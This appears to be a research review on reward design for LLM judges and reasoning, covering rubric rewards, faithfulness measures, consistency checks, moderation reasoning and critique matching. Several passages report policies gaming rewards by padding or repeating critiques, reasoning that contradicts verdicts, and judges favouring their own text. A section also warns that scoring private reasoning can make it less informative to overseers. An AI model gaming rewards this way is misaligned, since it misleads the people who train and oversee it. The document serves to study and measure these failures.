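For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 300 steps and 16 rollouts per prompt, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on a direct rating, implicit rubric rewards raised scores in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Their advantage over a rating with a reference answer was small but consistent. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as "the response is concise", did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt.

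The smaller GPQA gain is better evidence than the HealthBench gain, because GPQA's multiple-choice questions have an answer key. GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also graded the HealthBench answers with a rubric.

A second experiment separated the contribution of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

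| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to a plain rating gained 7.8 points, adding a rubric written without one gained 8.1, and doing both gained 12. A reference answer and a rubric therefore seem to help partly in the same way, by showing the judge what a good answer to this particular question contains. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference rating, but the difference is 0.3 points.

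The scores for the clinicians' rubrics and the reference-based synthetic ones are also too close to rank. What appears to be the same synthetic set-up scored 37.2% in another of the paper's tables, so repeating a run can apparently change the score by more than the 1.1 points separating the two kinds of rubric. The better synthetic rubrics still relied on experts, because they drew on reference answers that clinicians had approved. Without those answers, the score fell by 3.9 points.

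The details of the rubric mattered less. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the category labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score. The researchers suggest this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Pitfalls worded the wrong way round could also explain it.

They also trained the policy with four different judges. Its scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with a rubric and from 22.0% to 25.4% with a plain rating. The rubric helped most with the smallest judge, which has 7 billion parameters, raising the score by 4.7 points. The gain didn't fall steadily as the judges got larger, since it was only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

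All of these models were old by late 2026, and few of the questions were judgement tasks. Half of the medical questions concern diagnosis, and 1.9% concern medical ethics.

Newer systems use the same design with much stronger models. *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) describes the training of Faraday, a research agent built on a Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task, guided by a meta-rubric, a set of instructions for writing rubrics. A judge built on OpenAI's Codex then scores the attempt and assigns credit to each turn, so a good final result no longer rewards every step equally. Working with Codex, Faraday beat the standard versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks of the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of science tasks it hadn't trained on. The developers' own rubric-based judge produced those percentages, so, as with the HealthBench results,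 some of the gain could come from exploiting gaps in the rubric.

### How well current judges judge

A current model can reliably tell whether a justification quotes the post, but it is much less clear whether it can tell a good argument from a weaker one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research, where there is no answer key and the best available standard is the opinion of experienced people.

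Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs.

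The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The weakest models chose it in about 41%. The margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and narrowly. Models that led on other benchmarks, such as Claude Opus 5, were near chance.

A model that disagrees with the labels isn't necessarily wrong, because the labels are the firm opinions of a few people. Before discussion and filtering, the human researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work, and 21% to different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. The human figure is also approximate. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs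 where another researcher had scored both proposals.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made a proper effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more effort, scoring 48% on its lowest reasoning setting and 60% on its highest.

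On this test, rating proposals one at a time instead of comparing them lowered Fable 5's score by only 2 points. Showing it the rubric that the human raters had used raised its score from 46% to 60%, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points from the same rubric. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

The most worrying result for training is on pairs of proposals that answer the same question. GRPO only compares outputs for the same prompt, so a training judge has to get these comparisons right. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs drawn from different questions, but if its overall score was 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. The models seem to have judged those pairs by how closely each proposal answered the question, which the rubric told them not to do. When the team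 removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points on average. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, though, and in most training, answering the prompt closely is a good thing.

Models do better at research decisions when they can see the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate agent ran them and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Judging a proposal in advance is a different skill, and an LLM judge in a training loop gets no such feedback on its scores.

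### Judges and their own work

Hong's study of Epoch's tasks also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A study of 20 models led by Jinming Yang, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more biased.

A preference for AI-written text isn't always a mistake, though. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished research to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases. Only a comparison with human judgement, as in the Epoch study, can show whether the judge is biased or right.

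If a judge favours text that resembles its own writing, the effect on training depends on what it compares. When all the rollouts in a group resemble the judge's writing equally, they get the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it. When some resemble it more than others, the policy is rewarded for imitating the judge. If the judge instead compares each rollout with a human answer, it may prefer every rollout, so they all get the same reward. A panel of judges from different model families can reduce the bias, but it can't correct errors that all the judges share.

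## Rewarding the reasoning that leads to the verdict

A judge can score a written justification by reading it, but reading is a poor test of private reasoning, which is meant to help the policy reach the right verdict. Suppose a policy writes 300 words of reasoning about Dana's post, covers every item in the rubric and returns "violation". If it would have returned "violation" without any reasoning, then the reasoning didn't help it reach the verdict, however good it looks.

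The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can't confirm that match from the text alone, so they measure and reward whether the verdict depends on the reasoning, whether the two agree, and whether the reasoning makes the verdict more accurate.

### Reasoning that matters and suffices

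Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use two measures. Causal importance is how much the policy's answer changes when the researchers cut its reasoning short:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

The reasoning has $T$ tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability that the policy gives its final answer if it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probabilities are, and ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms.

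Suppose the policy ends its reasoning about Dana's post 95% sure of "violation". If it was already 95% sure before it started, the reasoning's causal importance is 0. If it was 50% sure for the first half of the reasoning and 95% sure for the rest, the score is about 0.10. If it was only 5% sure for the first half, strongly favouring the wrong verdict, the score is about 0.36. The score is therefore higher when the reasoning changes the policy's mind than when it settles a doubt, and it is zero when the reasoning confirms a correct first impression.

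Sufficiency is whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone:

$$\text{SR} = 1 \text{ when } a_{\text{with}} = a_{\text{without}}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ when they differ}$$

The researchers remove any statement of the answer from the reasoning and have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, work out an answer from what is left. Its answer is $a_{\text{with}}$ when it can also see the question and $a_{\text{without}}$ when it can't. If the model needs to see Dana's post to reach the same answer, the reasoning has left something out.

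Both measures work less well with two labels. A policy that starts undecided and never leans towards the other verdict can't score above 0.31 on causal importance. Two guesses at a two-way verdict match at least half the time, though GPT-4o-mini was allowed to reply that it found no answer. Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with more than two possible answers.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 puzzles and exercises, such as small sudokus and matrix operations, and rewarded only for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks causal importance finished below 0.1, which means the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to reason. A Llama model trained on one puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

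This is probably because the models didn't need to reason on these tasks. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly. Direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average than reasoning first on tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, but reasoning first was 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. On hard competition mathematics, training on correctness alone raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

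This helps to reconcile the result with a more optimistic one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, GRPO with a correctness reward makes sound reasoning more likely. One assumption is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. But if the policy can reach the answer without using its reasoning, the two success rates are nearly equal and training barely favours sound reasoning. Two-label verdicts also narrow the gap, because guesses are often right. The proof doesn't rule out a decline in sound reasoning, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which correctness-only training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

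### Paying for dependence

Yu and colleagues next made their measures part of the reward. They tested them in separate runs, adding either sufficiency or causal importance to the score for a correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \text{CIR}$$

A weight of 1 on the added term gave the best results. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The paper presents these results as training curves, without final values. Three further runs with a weight of 0.8 on causal importance also matched the usual accuracy, but the team didn't have the resources to repeat the sufficiency runs.

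A model could inflate its sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the second model no longer needs to be given it separately. The team checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency still improved.

However, making answers depend more on the reasoning didn't make the reasoning correct. In one published sample, the task is to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained on causal importance fills two lists with numbers it never derives and answers 557. The model trained on sufficiency works out that both possible patterns need 10 swaps, then gives the minimum as −1. Both responses contain concrete steps that lead to an answer, which is roughly what the rewards encouraged.

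Showing the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning helped more than the added rewards did. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both collapsed, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions by o3-mini, with the final answers removed. With 64 solutions per task, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and under 0.1 without any solutions. Accuracy rose from around 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of solutions. The added rewards can't supply the knowledge in those solutions, and they didn't reliably help on tasks the model almost always failed.

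*Why2Speak* (2026), which trained policies that can abstain from acting, had less success. A reward for depending on the reasoning improved nothing, including the dependence it targeted. The paper's explanation is that a policy can learn to rely on having some text in the reasoning slot, whatever its content. A control with meaningless filler of the same shape would distinguish this from reliance on the reasoning itself, but causal importance has no such control. Results also varied more across three random seeds of the correctness-only run than across rewards, so a single run per reward is weak evidence.

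Faithfulness may also trade off against accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), Qwen3-14B learned from a faithfulness reward and a correctness reward when each was used alone, but the two largely cancelled out when added together, and the correctness part stopped improving. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) had more success with training that makes information about the answer pass through the reasoning instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. This improved the paper's measures of faithfulness on arithmetic, code repair and competition mathematics, and made the models' shortcuts easier to see.

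### Reasoning that agrees with the verdict

The sufficiency formula compares the second model's two answers with each other, not with the policy's verdict. Reasoning that clearly supports "no violation" could therefore score 1 even if the policy answered "violation". Such contradictions are easier to detect than decorative reasoning, and several teams have found that training that rewards only correctness makes the contradictions more common.

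In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams. On the law questions, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer rose from 7% to 31%. In many of these responses, the reasoning treated several options as plausible, but the answer included only some of them. In others, the reasoning settled on one option and the answer gave another. Contradictions were more common when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the model was hedging on questions that were hard for it.

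Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, saw a smaller drop on questions about images and videos. Both teams then rewarded consistency. The table gives the percentage of responses in which an LLM judge found that the reasoning and the answer agreed:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness reward only | With a consistency reward |
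|---|---|---|---|
| Law exam | 92.3 | 69.3 | 94.1 |
| Medical exam | 88.7 | 81.3 | 89.5 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| MMVU (video questions) | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |

In every row, the consistency reward mostly undid the damage. The final figures are only 0.5 to 2.3 points above where the models began.

The damage doesn't always occur. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which studies something closer to a judgement task, the model trained only on correct answers was about 2 points more consistent than the untrained one. Fine-tuning on explanations that a stronger model wrote to fit the correct label raised consistency by another 7 points.

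### How a consistency reward works

Lin and colleagues use a second 7-billion-parameter model as the checker. It reads the reasoning, lists the options the reasoning supports, and compares them with the final answer. The policy loses reward if they differ or if the checker can't determine which options the reasoning supports. For Dana's post, the checker would only have to check that the conclusion "so the ban applies" agrees with the verdict "violation". It wouldn't have to establish whether the ban really applies.

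Checking consistency is much easier than grading. When the researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model to look for any error in the reasoning, the share of answers that were both correct and consistent was 51.1%, no better than the 51.4% from training on correctness alone. When it checked only for consistency, the same model caught 94% of the contradictions that a much larger model found. The checker still has to be large enough, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model caught only 40%.

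The complete method raised the share of correct and consistent answers to 58.9%, averaged over law and medicine. Plain accuracy barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.3%. Without the step that rewrites easy questions into harder ones, accuracy was 59.3%, so the consistency training by itself seems to have slightly reduced accuracy. Experts who had passed the relevant professional exams rated 50 responses and scored correctness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for correctness-only training.

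A policy can also avoid contradicting itself by reasoning less. When Lin and colleagues applied the consistency reward from the start, responses became much shorter and more superficial. They prevented this by first training the policy for 15 steps with a reward for examining one option at a time, whether or not its answer was correct. Once the policy had learned to do this, they replaced that reward with the consistency and correctness rewards.

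Huang and colleagues reward consistent reasoning without using a checker. After the policy answers a question, they shuffle the answer options and have it answer again from the same reasoning. They give the largest bonus to rollouts whose two answers are the same and correct. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on the video tests and 1.5 on the mathematics tests, compared with ordinary GRPO.

Their results also depend on how consistency is measured. On MMVU, correctness-only training raised the share of answers that survived shuffling from 31.4% to 49.8%, but lowered the judge's consistency figure. The earlier model had learned to end its reasoning with phrases like "the answer is (C)", which point to the wrong option once option C changes. Shuffling exposes this habit, but a judge that compares the reasoning with the original answer misses it because the two match.

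*GRPO-CARE* (2025) gives correct rollouts a bonus based on the probability that a slowly updated reference model assigns to the right answer given their reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* argues that this signal becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. In its own run that rewarded only correctness, the rate of inconsistent responses rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

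Its remedy is to have a judge rank the correct rollouts for each prompt by the quality of their reasoning. Suppose all four rollouts are correct, and the judge puts A first, B and C tied, and D last. The ranking adds 0.5 to A's reward and subtracts 0.5 from D's, giving totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A plain correctness reward would give all four an advantage of 0, and so no training signal, whereas the ranking gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Incorrect rollouts still get 0, so good reasoning can never raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's.

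With this reward, 54.7% of answers were both correct and consistent, compared with 47.4% when only correctness was rewarded and 52.3% when the judge scored each rollout separately. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.9%. Repeated rankings of the same rollouts also varied 38% less than repeated separate scores did.

Moderation allows another kind of consistency check, because a platform has many rules and the verdict on the whole set should follow from the verdicts on each rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) rewards a model when its verdict on the whole set is consistent with the single-rule verdicts. A frozen copy of the model produces the single-rule verdicts before training, sampling two per rule. The model being trained therefore can't earn the reward by changing them, but if the copy misreads a rule, the reward will reflect that mistake.

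Every consistency reward has a version of this problem. In rollout C from the first section, the verdict that Dana's post broke the rule is correct and consistent with the reasoning, but the reasoning relies on a threat that isn't in the post.

### Reasoning that improves the verdict

A more practical test is whether the policy judges better with its reasoning than without it. In moderation, it may not. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared moderation models built on the same base with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning changed only about 5% of verdicts. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning generally improved safety classification, but that models did better without it when they had to keep false alarms below 1%. With one Llama model, reasoning turned 63 correct "safe" verdicts into false alarms, although it also corrected errors.

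*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) built this comparison into the reward. AdaGuard is a moderation model from the bank Capital One that checks a user's message against each rule in a list. It can reason about every rule, none, or only those it labels difficult.

In the last of these modes, whenever the policy chooses to reason about a rule, the trainer also samples a verdict on the same message and rule from the policy with reasoning turned off. The reward depends on both verdicts. A judge then rates the reasoning, and the rating scales the reward:

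| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without | Base reward | Best-rated reasoning | Worst-rated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 | +2.25 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.875 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.125 |
| Right | Right (hard case) | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Right | Right (easy case) | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

If the policy skips the reasoning, it earns +1 for a right verdict and −0.5 for a wrong one. A case is classed as hard or not based on how often three other models agreed about it beforehand.

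Suppose that on a hard case the policy is right half the time without reasoning, and that reasoning corrects half of its wrong verdicts but makes a tenth of its right ones wrong. Under the base rewards, reasoning earns 0.58 on average and skipping it earns 0.25. On an easy case where the policy is already right 95% of the time, reasoning with the same effects again earns about 0.58, while skipping it earns 0.93. The reward therefore favours reasoning only where the policy makes enough errors to correct.

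The limits on the quality rating prevent well-written reasoning from reducing the penalty for a wrong verdict. They also prevent unnecessary reasoning from getting a higher reward than a correct verdict given without reasoning. This would otherwise happen because the judge can give top marks to a polished explanation of an obvious case. AdaGuard uses a separate reward for whether the policy reasoned when it should have, and normalises that reward separately.

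### What AdaGuard gained

The main tests measured the F1 score of a version of AdaGuard built on Gemma4-E4B, a small open model:

| Mode | F1 on unseen rules | Average F1 on all tests | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 86.6 | 89.3 | 2.6 |
| Always reasons | 88.2 | 89.7 | 11.6 |
| Chooses when to reason | 88.2 | 90.3 | 7.5 |

The mode that chose when to reason scored 1 point higher overall than the one that never reasoned, but took nearly three times as long. On WildGuard, one of the public benchmarks, it scored a point lower.

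Reasoning helped more on hard cases than the averages show. With a second, weaker base model, Nemotron-Nano-4B, reasoning raised F1 on hard cases from 21.8 to 44.9, and choosing when to reason did about as well. On easy cases, scores barely differed between modes.

Reasoning also made many correct verdicts wrong. Near the end of training, when the Gemma model chose to reason, reasoning corrected the verdict in about 23% of cases and spoiled it in about 17%. For the Nemotron model, the figures were 20% and 18%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model that samples two verdicts on a borderline case will sometimes give different ones. In training, this adds noise to the reward. The paper describes the two samples as drawn under matched settings, but it lists a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.9 for the main rollouts and 0.3 for the comparison verdicts.

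The ablations show what the comparison contributed. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained four versions from the same starting point and measured F1 on individual rules:

| Reward | F1 | Share of rules reasoned about |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and quality rating | 80.0 | 37% |
| Comparison only | 78.1 | 25% |
| Quality rating only | about 80 | nearly 100% |
| Neither | about 80 | nearly 100% |

The policy learned to reason about few of the rules when the reward included the comparison, whereas without it the policy was reasoning about almost everything by about step 60. Reasoning less lowered accuracy, but the quality rating made up the loss. The full reward therefore reduced the reasoning used per verdict at the same accuracy, and there's no sign that it taught the policy to judge better.

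The policy could in principle collect more +1.5 rewards if its verdicts without reasoning got worse. Its F1 of 89.3 without reasoning suggests that this didn't happen. The score of 88.2 on unseen rules needs more caution, because models wrote those rules and their labels through the same process that produced the training data.

### Leaving private reasoning out of the reward

Under any of these rewards, a policy may learn to write private reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows how it reached the verdict. People overseeing the model would then learn less from reading that reasoning.

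A trainer can avoid that direct pressure by leaving the content of the private reasoning out of the reward. For example, the reward for *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a moderation model for text, images, video and audio, covers the output format, the accuracy of the verdict and the length of the reasoning.

Unscored reasoning still changes during training, because GRPO applies the rollout's advantage to every token. The rise in contradictions on the law exam, for example, happened under a reward that ignored the reasoning. Whether to score the reasoning also depends on who needs to read it. Meta's moderation models produce no other explanation, so their trainers had a reason to score it. If a model writes a separate justification for the user, the trainer can score that and leave the private reasoning unscored.

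## Rewarding the written justification

One way to score the written justification for Dana's post is to compare it with one that an experienced moderator wrote about the same post. This requires people to write down their reasons. Alternatively, a judge could read several of the policy's justifications and pick the best-argued one. This needs no human-written justifications, but it assumes that a policy that learns to argue better will also judge better.

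### Right choices with flawed reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models that read two chatbot responses, write a short critique (the written justification) and choose the better response (the verdict). In one example, both responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly chooses response A, but writes that both are accurate and A is better structured. The human reviewer preferred A because B gets some of the history wrong. The model's critique is therefore false, but the model would still receive the full reward if only its choice were scored.

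The team measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons in which people explained their preferences. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 44% of the time for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, and 34% and 26% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025. RM-R1 chose correctly in about 65% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, so it gave a correct choice with a flawed critique in roughly 29% of all comparisons.

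Models rarely wrote a sound critique and then made the wrong choice. On mathematics problems, models hardly ever reached a right answer through invalid working, which fits the earlier point that lucky guesses are mostly a problem when there are few possible verdicts.

### Matching reasons instead of grading them

"Flawed" here means that the critique shared too few of the human critique's main points. A more obvious test is to ask a model whether the critique is sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then checked how often each method agreed with their labels:

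| Model | Asked whether the critique is sound | Asked to match its main points to the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Matching did better with every model, probably because the human has already found what matters and the model only has to look for it. GPT-4o mini's 27% is much worse than a coin flip. It could have scored that low by approving nearly everything, if most of the 49 critiques were bad. Judges tend to err in that direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that wrongly endorsed answers made up at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of the 20 set-ups it examined.

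With only 49 critiques, the 95% intervals are wide: about 60–84% for the 73% figure and 81–97% for the 92% figure. The team used GPT-5 mini in training to save money, so about one in seven of the model's decisions might be wrong.

Such errors also affect the inconsistency rates, which relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's matching. If Gemini misjudged sound and flawed critiques equally often, the true rate for its own critiques would be about 21% rather than 26%, while RM-R1's would hardly change.

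### The reward for a matching critique

The matching model counts the main points in both critiques. Precision, $P$, is the share of the policy's points that the human also made. Recall, $Q$, is the share of the human's points that the policy found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

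where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bonus. A wrong choice gets nothing, however good its critique.

Suppose a moderator gives two reasons for ruling against Dana's post: it asks readers to contact her, and the exception for criticising a public job doesn't cover that. A justification that gives only the first reason has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and it gets the bonus. If it also alleges a threat, its precision and F1 both fall to 0.5 and it loses the bonus. But adding a true reason that the moderator hadn't thought of would have the same effect.

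The matching instructions add a rule for fatal errors, such as serious factual mistakes. If the human critique identifies one, that error becomes the only human point that counts. A policy that finds the error and makes one other main point has an F1 of 0.67. If it makes two other main points, its F1 is 0.5 and it gets no bonus.

The bonus matters most when every rollout in a group chooses correctly, since the choice alone then gives no training signal. In those groups, any positive $\lambda$ has the same effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

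### Padding and repetition

Wang and colleagues first tried rewarding recall alone. Suppose the policy lists ten points about Dana's post, including both of the moderator's. Its recall is 1, the maximum, although the other eight points match nothing. Extra points can raise recall but never lower it, so the policy learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. F1 discourages this because the same list would score only 0.33.

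In longer runs, the policy learned to exploit F1 too, by repeating the same critique many times. The bonus rose while the choices became less accurate. The team then told the matching model to check for repetition first and give any repetitive critique a score of zero.

### Extending the signal to unexplained labels

Most preference data records people's choices but not their reasons. In the main experiment, about 36,000 of the 164,000 comparisons came with human critiques. To cover the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the policy's critique. They trained it on the comparisons with human critiques, where they could calculate the reward directly.

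On the other comparisons, a right choice gets a reward of 1 plus any amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1. A prediction of 1.3 adds 0.3, and a prediction of 0.8 adds nothing. A wrong choice still gets 0.

A MetaRM trained only once became less accurate as the policy's critiques changed, so the team updated it at every training step, using the policy's latest critiques of the comparisons that also had human critiques. In one test, this worked about as well with half of the human critiques as with all of them. Updating the MetaRM added less than a point of average accuracy over keeping it fixed. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus only where human critiques existed did worse than giving no bonus, which the team attributes to conflicting signals.

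Rewarding matched critiques also improved the choices. With the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on all seven benchmarks, averaging 63.4% accuracy compared with 61.6% without it. (The paper reports an average of 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques used a wider vocabulary, with more words like "incorrect" and "unusable" and fewer like "comprehensive" and "clear".

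### A second test of human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Alibaba, breaks human explanations into separate reasons. Each of the model's reasons can match at most one of these, which prevents a vague reason from counting as several matches. The reward is the match score if the model's choice is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a right choice with no matching reasons also gets no reward.

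The match score is average precision, which gives more credit when the matching reasons come early in the list:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the policy's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If the human gave two reasons and the policy lists them first and second, it scores 1. If it lists them ninth and tenth, it scores 0.16. However, unmatched reasons after the last match do not lower the score, so the policy can still pad the end of its list.

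| Training | Human reasons matched | Human reasons matched, creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% | 18% |
| Reward for the choice only | 21% | 17% | 62% |
| Reward for the choice and the reasons | 37% | 25% | 0.05% |

Training on the choice alone made the model's reasons less like people's and much more one-sided. Adding the match score reversed this on data similar to the training data, but on creative writing the trained model scored only 1.4 points higher than the untrained one.

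Rewarding the written justification along with the verdict also made the verdicts more accurate. Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. When the researchers rewarded only the justification, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

The two Alibaba studies measured different things, so their results on whether matching needs a strong model don't necessarily conflict. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that average scores over hundreds of examples were almost identical with a weaker and a stronger matching model, but such averages can agree closely even when many individual decisions are wrong. There were large differences in the 49-critique test, which looked at individual decisions. GRPO uses those decisions, so this test is more relevant to training, despite its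 small size.

### A tournament of arguments

Human reasons are harder to use as a reference when people disagree about the verdict, as they do in many moral dilemmas. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried rewarding the quality of the argument instead. They hypothesised that better arguments would lead to better moral judgements.

The 156 dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic solver confirmed that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties, so the policy couldn't score well by proposing an easy compromise. Each prompt assigned the policy one of five ethical frameworks to argue from, such as utilitarianism or care ethics.

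The policy was a small Gemma-4 model, which wrote eight arguments per prompt. The same model then acted as the training judge and compared all 28 pairs in both orders, making 56 comparisons. If it changed its preference when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. From these results the trainer estimated a strength $s_i$ for each argument, using a model of paired contests that allows ties:

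$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

The parameter $\nu > 1$ controls how common ties are. With $\nu = 2$, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third.

The reward then subtracts a penalty for length $\ell_i$, measured against the average length $\bar\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of the group:

$$r_i = s_i - 0.3 \times \frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

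The advantage is this reward minus the average of the other seven, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The update applies directly only to the visible argument, not to the private reasoning.

The judge did recognise good arguments to some extent. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it gave the same preference about two-thirds of the time whichever argument came first, and 78.5% of those consistent preferences agreed with human raters. Agreement reached 93% on the pairs where the raters' preferences were strongest. A 31-billion-parameter judge was consistent on 89% of the pairs, but agreed with the raters only slightly more often (80.4%).

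### More consistent verdicts, no better judgement

The researchers tested the policy on three other sets of questions: ambiguous moral choices, posts asking for everyday advice, and fables with five possible morals. They also tested the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
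| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Answer accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training more than halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options, but it barely changed sycophancy, measured here by siding with whoever tells the story. Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8), and the policy became more likely to accept the user's framing.

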